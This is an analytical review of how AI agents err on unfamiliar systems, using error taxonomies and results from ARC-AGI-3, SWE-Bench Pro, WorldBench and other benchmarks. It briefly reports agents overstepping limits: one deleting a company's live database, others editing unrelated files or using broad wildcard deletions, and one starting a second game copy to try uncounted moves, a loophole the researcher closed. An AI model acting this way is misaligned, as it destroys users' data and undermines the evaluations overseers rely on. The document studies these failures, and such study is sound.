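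Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a more specific problem. For multiple-choice questions, the original paper's main method combines a model's attempts in a way that gives nearly all the weight to its most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias disappears and all the error counts as variance. A model that picks the right letter in eight attempts out of nine therefore scores 1.0, the maximum, while one that picks the same wrong letter eight times and the right one once scores 0.125. As models become more accurate, more of their most common answers are correct, so the score rises towards 1 even if they change their answers less often.

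Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. These included how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, as they did on GPQA.

Both results can hold because the inconsistent share of errors can rise while their number falls, as the wrong-model share did in the earlier example. The share describes what kind of error remains. A larger share is not evidence that larger models behave more erratically, and in these data they behave less erratically.

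### Later models

Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on length with their successors. The closest later evidence also comes from Graham and colleagues, who asked 16 chat models the same 175 questions 20 times each. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups, where no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

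The chat models rarely contradicted themselves. Their answers to a question expressed the equivalent of 1.06 positions on average. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Graham and colleagues deliberately made this test easy to pass. They wanted to flag only glaring contradictions, so they chose short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. The models had no tools, and most of the newer ones had their reasoning mode switched off. A model could answer the drink-driving question consistently and still make a different mistake each time it repairs a large program. The study suggests that current models don't give erratic answers to simple questions, but it can't confirm or refute the finding about long tasks.

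### Shared beliefs and fresh guesses

Even if that finding holds for current agents, their remaining errors need not be slips. Bias and variance describe whether an error recurs, whereas Reason's classes describe how it arose. Errors in any of his classes can be consistent or inconsistent, as variations on the test-server example show.

| Type of error | Same error in every attempt (bias) | Error differs between attempts (variance) |
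|---|---|---|
| Slip | A habitual command intrudes on a sound plan every time | The agent mistypes a path once |
| Lapse | The harness always cuts the instruction to spare the results folder | The agent overlooks the instruction in some attempts |
| Rule-based mistake | The agent always follows the recipe from the platform it knows best | The agent borrows a recipe from a different platform each time |
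| Knowledge-based mistake | The agent always infers that the replica is a one-way copy | The agent forms a new theory of the replica each time |

Whether an agent repeats the same knowledge-based mistake across attempts or makes different ones probably depends on the cues available. A misleading label leads every attempt towards the same theory, while a label such as "vol-2" leaves the agent to guess, so its guesses may differ. Even if most errors on hard tasks were found to be inconsistent, most of them could still be knowledge-based mistakes.

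Scoring by outcome also makes it harder to tell bias from inconsistency. Ten attempts with ten different wrong theories would count as pure bias if all ten failed the only test. Conversely, an agent might hold the same false belief about the replica in every attempt but get varying results because it mistyped the delete command in half of them and so left the data intact.

The comparison with industrial accidents has the same weakness. The AI that turns to French poetry has something like a lapse of attention, whereas the operator who misread the gauge at Three Mile Island was following a procedure, and another crew with the same training might well have misread it too.

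The difference between a shared belief and a fresh guess matters most to anyone trying to remove errors by running an agent several times. Hägele and colleagues tested a version of this by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, but bias did not change.

Majority voting can make a wrong answer more likely when the agent holds a false belief on most attempts. Suppose an engineer asks the agent five times whether emptying the replica is safe and takes the majority answer. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of the false belief, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time, but at 80% it is wrong about 94% of the time. The engineer would also have to take the vote before the agent acts. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, where one usually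 can't return to an earlier state.

False beliefs that persist across repeated sampling are common enough to measure, at least in older models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked science and trivia questions of nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Whenever a model's main answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent. Larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

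That is the reverse of what *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts for hard tasks, but it fits the paper's results for easy questions, where error-incoherence fell with model size. Trivia questions mostly call for a stored fact. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception will repeat it, whereas its attempts at a long derivation can diverge at many points. An agent on an unfamiliar service can err in both ways. It may have a settled false belief about what "replica" means and still have to guess how the service schedules its backups.

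Tan and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between a model's answers could reveal its errors. The detector they used groups ten answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. They scored it by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Adding signals from a second model helped, since models often don't share these errors.

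When a failed task succeeds on a rerun, an engineer learns that the agent doesn't always make the error. The rerun doesn't show whether the agent had mistyped something or had guessed wrongly about the system and then guessed better. Distinguishing the two would require running the same agent repeatedly on the same unfamiliar system and comparing the theories in its notes as well as the results, which none of these studies did.

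## The view that capable agents learn unfamiliar systems and check first

A third view is that a capable agent would find out how an unfamiliar system works, whereas both views so far assume it has to guess. Before emptying the replica on the test server, the agent could put a throwaway file there and see whether it turns up in the main copy, which would take about a minute. If the file does turn up, changes travel in both directions, and emptying the replica would destroy the data.

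On this view, competence includes exploring a system and knowing when to check a belief about it, just as it includes typing a path correctly. Wrong world models should then become rarer as agents improve, perhaps as fast as slips and lapses do, and there would be no reason to expect most of the remaining errors to be knowledge-based mistakes.

Defenders of this view can answer each of the three arguments that wrong models persist. Training removes errors with immediate feedback first, but an agent can't repair a large, unfamiliar program without learning how it works, so rewarding finished repairs also rewards learning. People give better agents less familiar work, but partly because those agents have already coped with unfamiliar work. A fluent agent runs into fewer error messages that would prompt it to read the documentation, but it may read the documentation anyway. Checking is also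 quick, since an agent can read a manual in seconds.

### When a check is worth its cost

A competent agent would not check everything. A simple rule is to check when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the agent is wrong, L is the loss if it acts on the wrong belief, and C is the cost of checking. Equivalently, the agent should check when p is above C / L. The rule assumes that a check always reveals the error in time. If it reveals only half of such errors, the threshold doubles.

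Suppose that wrongly emptying the replica would make the engineer repeat 500 minutes of benchmark runs, and that a thorough check takes 10 minutes. The threshold for checking is 10 / 500, or 2%. An agent that puts its chance of being wrong at 1% expects to lose 5 minutes by acting, which is less than the check would take, so it acts without checking. If the true risk is 30%, the expected loss is 150 minutes. The agent has applied the rule correctly but made a bad decision, because the rule depends on calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success), and language models tend to be overconfident.

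A quicker check would prevent this agent's mistake. The one-minute test lowers the threshold to 0.2%, so an agent that estimates 1% runs it. This may be the best argument for the third view, because an agent that can check quickly enough needs only a slight doubt and doesn't have to estimate the risk accurately. But an agent that never considered that a replica could sync in both directions has no doubt, so a quicker check doesn't help it.

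A false world model can also make an agent underestimate how much a mistake would cost in time or data. Suppose the agent correctly estimates a 30% chance that emptying the replica is a mistake, but thinks the worst outcome is a 20-minute rebuild from the main copy. It expects to lose an average of 6 minutes by acting, so it skips the 10-minute check. Better calibration about that probability wouldn't have helped, because the agent underestimated the loss due to its false belief about how the data flows.

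### Games without instructions

The most direct evidence on whether agents can learn unfamiliar systems comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026.

In the games of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, select a cell, or undo the last move. An AI model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine several mechanics. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblance to existing games. They considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of ten members of the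 public solved all of it the first time they saw it.

Investigators classifying an agent's errors seldom know what is new to the agent. These games largely avoid that difficulty because they are deliberately novel and most are private. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration, uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and reserves the last 55 for a competition.

A player's score on each completed level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number, with the result squared. If people need 10 actions and an agent takes 100, the agent scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more in the total. A total near zero means an agent completed few levels or used far more actions than people do, and a total near 100% means it completed nearly every level about as efficiently as people do. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking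 between moves doesn't lower the score.

### False theories in 160 replays

At first, the results seemed to support the view that the remaining errors come from an agent's wrong model of the system. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of public games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On the semi-private set, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. For each public game, the staff wrote down a winning strategy, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring failures and called the first the most dominant, but gave no counts.

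In that most common failure, a model saw what an action did but didn't figure out how the whole game worked. In the game cd82, the player has to recreate a target picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Opus knew by step 4 that one key rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply paint. It never concluded that it should turn the bucket the right way before dipping it, and it scored 0%. This is a knowledge-based mistake because Opus was reasoning from its own observations with an incomplete understanding of the game.

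Models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. This is a rule-based mistake because GPT-5.5 applied its understanding of a familiar game, and its reliance on the resemblance is an example of Reason's similarity bias. However, that label may overstate GPT-5.5's confidence. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, an article in The Decoder, quotes the model's reasoning as "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle", which sounds like a guess.

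The last failure was winning a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this error, and winning removed the most obvious reason to question the theory. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus decided that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Opus arguably made a knowledge-based mistake when it invented the teleport theory, and a rule-based one when it carried a method that had worked into a level where it didn't fit.

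Under the strict convention, the replays contain both knowledge-based and rule-based mistakes. All three failures are knowledge-based under the looser convention, which includes any mistake caused by a false model of an unfamiliar system.

The two models also differed in how firmly they held their theories. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it aggressively. In cn04 it had worked out how to rotate and place a shape by step 23, but by step 60 it was pursuing meaningless signs of progress. GPT-5.5 was more likely to state the right idea and then not use it. In ar25, a game built on mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Only Opus's behaviour fits the description of acting decisively on a wrong picture. GPT-5.5's behaviour is closer to indecision, though ARC Prize had to infer this from runs in a special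 mode that draws out explicit descriptions, because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Four months later, models no longer failed at most of these games. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the semi-private set using the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's context management to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long.

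In the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human, so the main difficulty for these models had been understanding the game rather than carrying out a plan. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after they learnt to win.

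Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic world model, written in a shorthand it made up as it played. In s5i5, it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the coordinates of the controls that changed them. It then wrote plans as sequences, such as extending one mechanism to length 3, retracting another to 2, and shortening the first to 1. In wa30, it used a single line to record the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. An agent that writes notes like these makes definite claims about the game, so a wrong prediction is easier to spot.

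The clearest example of checking comes from another harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. This is what the third view predicts, but it is a single example that ARC Prize selected. Nobody has reported how often Astra tests its beliefs before acting on them.

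The games may also have been less new to Astra than they seemed. When the foundation described the benchmark in April, it warned that developers could raise scores by training models on many similar games. It believed something like this had happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cited a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' code for colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. Nobody has shown that Astra had such training, and the private games are deliberately different from the public ones. If Astra was trained this way, some of its success would come from applying familiar rules well and would be weaker evidence of how it copes with novelty.

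The Live Science article *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) reports criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, and notes that rival developers have no access to the harness behind the 99.9% score. These objections apply mainly to that score, because the 62.7% comes from an interface that ARC Prize uses for every provider. The lower score is still more than a hundred times GPT-5.5's.

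### Lost reasoning that looks like misunderstanding

Some of the earlier failures may not have involved false theories. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees write that they were puzzled because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released between GPT-5.5 and Astra, had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the benchmark.

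They found two causes in the official harness. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 screens at most.

When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests, but ARC Prize later tested Astra in both harnesses and saw a gain in the same direction.

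A model that works out a mechanic and then loses its reasoning may act as if it had never understood it, which would make the error closer to a lapse than to a knowledge-based mistake. GPT-5.5's drift from one arcade game to another is roughly what one would expect from a player who has to interpret the screen from scratch every turn. Opus did something similar in ar25, where it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis and then drifted into invented rules about punching holes. Lost reasoning explains the teleport theory in ka59 less well, because that false belief survived from one level to the next.

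The two sets of results give a rough idea of how much memory mattered. OpenAI's changes recovered 25 of the 86.7 points that Sol had been missing, or 29%. For Astra at its highest reasoning effort, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, recovering 96% of the missing points. The comparison is loose, because the two models played different sets of games and a score is not a count of errors. Keeping its reasoning could also help a model form a correct theory, not just remember one. Still, nearly all of Astra's losses in the standard harness disappeared when it could keep its reasoning, so it is hard to attribute them to an inability to understand the games. In this case, the more capable model's remaining failures look more like lapses than its predecessor's do, the opposite of what the view about wrong models predicts.

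### Requiring an agent to test its theory

Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at the AI company SingularityNET, studied whether making agents check their world models helps. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier system, in which the agent wrote a Python program that simulated the game it was playing. The agent tested the program against everything it had seen, simplified it, and planned moves by running it. The system worked reasonably well, but it combined several methods, so nobody could tell which ones mattered.

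Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore compared four versions of a simpler agent:

- The text version had to keep a written description of how the game worked.
- The executable version also had to maintain a program that simulated the game.
- The simplification version also received regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
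- The verification version also received a program that replayed every recorded attempt through the simulation. Each predicted screen had to match the real one cell by cell.

All four could write and run code at any time. Rodionov ran each version once on each of the 25 public games, using two OpenAI models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the average scores.

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
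|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The verification version scored highest in every row, but its lead over the text version ranged from about 2 to 13 points. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price. Requiring a simulation did not reliably help, and it lowered the scores with GPT-5.5. Model and reasoning effort affected scores more than the version did. The text version's score more than doubled between the first row and the last.

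A follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol continued the pattern. At the model's highest effort setting, the text version scored 96.0% and the verification version 98.8%, and both completed every level. The text version needed 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong model could therefore learn all of these games without being required to test its theory against the record. Rodionov suggests that agents without the supplied checking program may sometimes write their own checks, which would fit the third view, but he did not test this.

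These results also show how much the harness matters. On the same public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning, and 96.0% as a coding agent with files and Python. Among other differences, Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions per level, whereas ARC Prize normally stops a model at five times the human baseline. Even so, a model with a fixed inability to understand unfamiliar systems would not improve this much with better tools. However, the public games are the easier ones, and Sol came out after their release, so it may have seen material about them in training.

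Other developers have built checking into their agents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, an agent that must show that a proposed rule explains the recorded history before it uses real moves on the rule. It also lists Tycho, which can have a simulation built and tested for planning. Tycho's developers report that it scored 100% on the public games.

Replaying the past is a limited check, though, because a simulation can match every recorded screen and still be wrong about a situation the agent has never tried. Rodionov describes two failures of the verification version as "tunnel vision". On one game, it scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, while the text version scored 90.6%. In a batch that he discarded after a computer restarted, it spent 1,008 actions on a first level where the human baseline was 61.

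He then added a prompt for agents that had lost a level and were using many actions on it. The prompt told the agent to look for overlooked evidence, form a new hypothesis, and state a different plan. Unlike the replay test, it gave the agent a reason to doubt a theory that still agreed with the record. The average score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, but he had also sped up the game software, so the prompt may not account for the whole increase.

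### When a wrong guess is cheap

In a game, the easiest way to check what a move does is often to make it. A wrong move uses one action, and a player who loses can restart the level. In the rule's terms, L is usually only a few times larger than C, and one move can serve as both the test and the attempt. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can learn from its errors, but hardly tests whether it knows which errors it must avoid. Its scoring counts a harmless move and a fatal one as one action each, although after a fatal move the player also needs more actions to replay the level.

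In a live system, a single action can do more harm than the agent's learning from it is worth. An agent that deletes a company's live database, as one did at the software company PocketOS, can't rely on an undo key. Rodionov's earlier system also included a program that predicted the result of each move, compared it with what happened, and cancelled the rest of the plan if the two differed. This works well when the first wrong step is harmless, but if that step empties the replica, the program detects the error only after the data is gone.

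Errors also show up sooner in the games than in live systems. The games' screens change only when the player acts, and ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are deterministic and closed-ended. If a player is wrong about which key rotates a bucket, the next frame shows the mistake. An agent with a false theory about the replica might not find out for hours if the service syncs on a schedule. If it looked at the main copy straight after a small test deletion, it would find everything in place, and the check would seem to confirm the false theory.

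Astra's efficiency may therefore have a drawback. An agent that needs half as many actions as a person commits to a conclusion after seeing less of how the system responds. Astra's inferences were nearly always right in these games, but drawing large conclusions from little evidence could be riskier on a service with hidden exceptions. A benchmark that penalises every extra move gives developers no reason to train agents out of this habit.

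An agent can sometimes make a live system as safe to experiment on as a game, by working on a test copy, asking for a dry run that lists what a command would delete, or trying the command on a throwaway file. Agents seem able to see the value of this. During development of the earlier system, according to Rodionov, one agent apparently started a second copy of its game, which would have let it try moves that didn't count. That defeated the purpose of the test, and he closed the loophole, but a careful engineer would want a practice copy before changing an unfamiliar service. An agent with such a copy could probably learn the service much as Astra learnt the games, but it would first have to suspect that it needed the practice.

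## Whether the mix of failures changes with capability

If misunderstandings of unfamiliar systems are the errors that remain in highly capable agents, they should make up a larger share of a strong model's failures than of a weak model's. Several studies have sorted agent failures by model, though none used Reason's classes. They offer some evidence that clumsy execution errors fall fastest as models improve, but much less that misunderstandings of unfamiliar systems take their place.

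### Six models on SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of failures, but it covers models available in September 2025, which newer ones have long since replaced. The benchmark asks an agent to fix a bug or add a feature in a real codebase, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The failure analysis covers runs on the 731 public tasks, each limited to 50 turns and $2.

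Deng and colleagues wrote the failure categories by hand after looking at a sample of runs, then gave GPT-5 the last 20 turns of every failed run. For each run, GPT-5 wrote a paragraph of reasoning and picked one category. Its labels were closer to human ones when it saw 20 turns than when it saw 10 or 40. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic labels matched human ones 87% of the time, but they don't report a match rate for their own labels.

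The paper's text defines a wrong solution as valid code that is incorrect, incomplete or misses the core problem. Wrong solutions made up 35.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's failures, and syntax errors made up 24.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, tool errors made up 38.8% and wrong solutions 18.0%. Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, had the highest tool-error rate mentioned in the text, at 42.0%. The researchers conclude that weaker models struggle with syntax and tools, while the best ones struggle to solve complex problems.

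Their full table doesn't support this. The shares below are its counts divided by each model's total failures, so they differ slightly from those in the text.

| Model | Tasks solved | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Tool use | Long context or loop | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 11% | 8% | 70% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 37% | 23% | 18% | 8% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 51% | 29% |
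| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 19% | 30% | 39% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 33% | 26% | 28% | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 12% | 23% | 42% | 11% | 12% |

The wrong-solution share does not rise consistently with capability. It increases from 12% for Qwen3 to 19% for Gemini and 37% for Opus, in order of capability, but the other three models do not fit this pattern. GPT-5 solved the most tasks and Qwen3 the fewest, yet their wrong-solution shares are almost the same. GPT-4o solved fewer than one task in twenty, and its share is nearly as high as that of Opus.

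The limits on the runs probably explain some of these differences. Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks in the paper's main results, but 17.6% in the runs used for the failure analysis. About half of its failures in the table are overlong contexts and loops, and the "other" category often includes runs that reached the cost limit. A larger budget would presumably have prevented many of these failures and changed the mix, even with the same model.

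The failure counts also don't match the success rates for any of the six models except GPT-5, and the mismatch is unexplained. GPT-4o's row adds up to 789 failures on 731 tasks. The table lists 689 failures for Opus, but its success rate implies about 565. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, though the mismatch can hardly account for GPT-5's 70%.

### Why a wrong solution need not be a knowledge-based mistake

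Any of Reason's classes of error can produce a wrong solution, and GPT-5 would have to label them all "wrong solution" because the categories record what went wrong with the output. Suppose an agent has to make a web shop show current prices, and the tests find an old one. The agent may have typed the wrong time limit for stored prices (a slip), forgotten a listed requirement (a lapse), or used a standard caching method that doesn't suit this shop (a rule-based mistake). It may also have worked out a false theory of how this unusual codebase refreshes its data (a knowledge-based mistake).

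Knowledge-based mistakes can also end up in other categories. An agent that misunderstands how a codebase is organised may edit the wrong file, and one that misunderstands its editing tool may never submit a patch. GPT-5's 380 tool-use failures could be slips in writing commands, or they could be knowledge-based mistakes that come from a false belief about an unfamiliar harness.

The method makes such beliefs hard to detect. If an agent forms a false theory on turn 5 and acts on it until turn 50, the judge receives only turns 31 to 50. The judge also has to choose one category, so it can't record both that an agent misunderstood a module and that it then made a syntax error while editing it. The paper's appendix describes a category for agents that misinterpret the objective and coherently pursue the wrong goal, but the results table has no column for it.

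The benchmark also doesn't measure how new a task is to the agent. It may even remove some novelty, because human experts added requirements and the names of expected functions to the task descriptions. Without these additions, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. Still, engineers seldom supply these details when they give an agent an unfamiliar system, so the benchmark probably offers fewer chances for knowledge-based mistakes than real work does.

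### Broken tasks produce wrong solutions too

A failed test may reflect a broken task rather than an error by the agent. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, or about 219, are broken. If every model failed all of these, they would account for about a third of Qwen3's failures in the table and 40% of GPT-5's. The share is larger for GPT-5 because a better model fails fewer of the working tasks.

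Broken tasks alone can produce the predicted trend in failure shares. A later model that solved every sound task and failed the 219 broken ones would submit valid code that doesn't pass the tests, so a judge would probably label nearly all of its failures wrong solutions. The wrong-solution share would approach 100% even though the model had misunderstood nothing. Some broken tasks may instead have tests that are too lenient, which would make this effect smaller.

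Weak tests let some wrong patches pass, so those failures are not counted. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a re-analysis of the original SWE-bench in which one agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% after correction for leaked solutions and weak tests. A patch based on a subtle misunderstanding seems more likely to pass a weak test than one with a syntax error. Test errors can therefore bias the mix of failures in either direction, and nobody has recalculated the SWE-Bench Pro table using only sound tasks.

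### Clumsy errors fall faster in office work

A more recent benchmark, *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and then emailing a colleague. Each workspace contained distractors, such as an old version of the file the agent needed. To succeed, an agent had to produce the right result and leave every unrelated file unchanged. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 49.2% of tasks and the weakest, EuroLLM-9B, on 10.8%.

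Ranaldi and colleagues put each failed run into one of five categories. Wrong output was the largest category for the stronger models. The smallest models most often ran out of steps, which accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. Unintended edits to other files made up a substantial share of failures for every model.

Rates are more informative than shares here, because they show which problems decline fastest.

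| | EuroLLM-9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed actions per task | 5.10 | 0.40 | 12.8 |
| Runs that reached the step limit | 58% | 10% | 5.8 |
| Runs that changed an unrelated file | 49.8% | 17.5% | 2.8 |
| Runs without the right result | 78.5% | 40.7% | 1.9 |

Malformed actions, which immediately produce an error message, are nearly 13 times rarer in Gemini 3.1 Pro than in EuroLLM-9B, while changes to unrelated files, which produce no error message, are less than three times rarer. This would be expected if training first removes the errors that get quick feedback. The share of failures in which the agent got the right result but also changed another file rises from about 12% for EuroLLM-9B to about 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, comparing two unrelated models is a weak test, and the failure categories overlap, since a run that reaches the step limit usually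 lacks the right result too.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* finds a broadly similar order of progress. Agents have improved most credibly at single tool calls and short, well-specified tasks, and least at plans that must satisfy several constraints at once and at long tasks, which also make lapses more likely.

When Ranaldi and colleagues inspected 400 WorldBench failures by hand, the most common pattern, at 24.6%, was editing a file whose name resembled the right one. The errors that persist don't look much like misunderstandings of unfamiliar systems. In one Italian task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to mark a building case as expired in the current register. It marked an outdated copy, then found and marked the current one, but left the first edit in place. The model could use a spreadsheet, so its error may have come from mistaking the old copy for the current one or from picking the wrong name from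 a list.

In another 17.8% of the inspected failures, the agent used a broad shell command where a narrower tool existed, for example deleting several files with a wildcard. In a further 15.2%, it used the wrong local format, such as an American date in an Italian document. That is a rule-based mistake if the agent thought the format was right, and a slip if it had planned to use the Italian format but used the American one out of habit. The researchers don't break these patterns down by model, so their results don't show which become more prominent as models improve.

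### Missing tool calls

Strong models also fail by leaving out steps. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and calendars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each run against a reference sequence of tool calls and sorted the failures into five types. Its verdicts on whether a run was correct matched those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

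Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models leave out required tool calls, while weaker ones choose the wrong tool or repeat the same call. The pattern is less clear when the results are averaged over the study's three agent frameworks.

| Model | Overall score | Missing call | Repeated call | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 47% | 22% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 53% | 20% | 13% |
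| GPT-5.2 Pro | 71% | 57% | 21% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Max | 68% | 39% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 22% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 37% | 31% | 24% |

GPT-OSS-120B is among the weakest models and has one of the highest shares of missing calls. Opus 4.5 is the strongest and has the lowest share of missing calls among the top three models. The pattern may have more to do with how each developer trains its models than with capability.

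Even where omissions make up a larger share of failures, they don't become more frequent. Opus 4.5 made wrong tool calls in about 18% of scenarios and DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 27%. If the shares in the table apply to those scenarios, Opus left out a required call in about 8 of every 100 scenarios and chose the wrong tool in about 3, while DeepSeek left out a required call in about 10 and chose the wrong tool in about 7. Omissions make up a larger share of Opus's failures mainly because its other errors are rarer, as the share formula predicts.

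In the study's example of a missing call, an agent creates a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. If the agent planned the check and then dropped it, the omission is a lapse. If it never planned the check, the omission is a rule-based mistake, because the agent failed to apply a good rule to a familiar kind of task. Most missing calls are probably one or the other. An agent that knew it had to check and chose not to would have committed a violation.

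Failing to call the calendar to check for conflicts would be a knowledge-based mistake only if the agent had worked out a false theory that made the check seem unnecessary, such as that the calendar rejects overlapping events by itself. An agent that simply assumes three o'clock is free has a false belief about what is currently in the calendar, not about how the calendar works. Missing checks can still make knowledge-based mistakes more harmful, because the skipped check may be the one that would have exposed the agent's false theory.

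An experiment by Naik and colleagues gives a little evidence about the cause. They added guardrails, programs that reviewed each proposed call and told the agent about missing steps and other problems. With the guardrails, Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed before, and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed. A reminder should easily fix a lapse, so many of the failures may have been faulty plans, but the guardrails, which ran on Sonnet 4.5, may also have missed the problem. Some omissions may have been reasonable shortcuts, since the judge compared each run with a single reference sequence. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three frameworks.

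### Wrong assumptions in 900 runs

The clearest support for a change in the mix comes from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025), which analysed 900 runs by three models, with 30 runs per model on each of ten tasks. The tasks involved creating files, extracting text, analysing tables and querying databases. Roig read every run himself, having first tried using AI models, including Sonnet 4.5, to analyse them. The models produced plausible patterns and cited specific runs, but their findings often failed to hold up when people checked them. This is a reason for caution about the automatic labels in the other studies.

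The weakest model, IBM's Granite 4 Small, failed 154 of its 300 runs, and the strongest, DeepSeek V3.1, failed 39. Roig doesn't give overall totals by cause, but his descriptions of each task allow a rough count.

| Model | Failures | Wrong assumptions about the data | Other causes | Share from wrong assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | 154 | about 53 | about 101 | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39 | 36 | 3 | 92% |

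Wrong assumptions fell by about a third, while other failures almost disappeared. Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the middle, failed 83 runs. Wrong assumptions could account for anywhere from a third to two-thirds of those failures, because some runs combined a wrong assumption with a collapse into repeated text.

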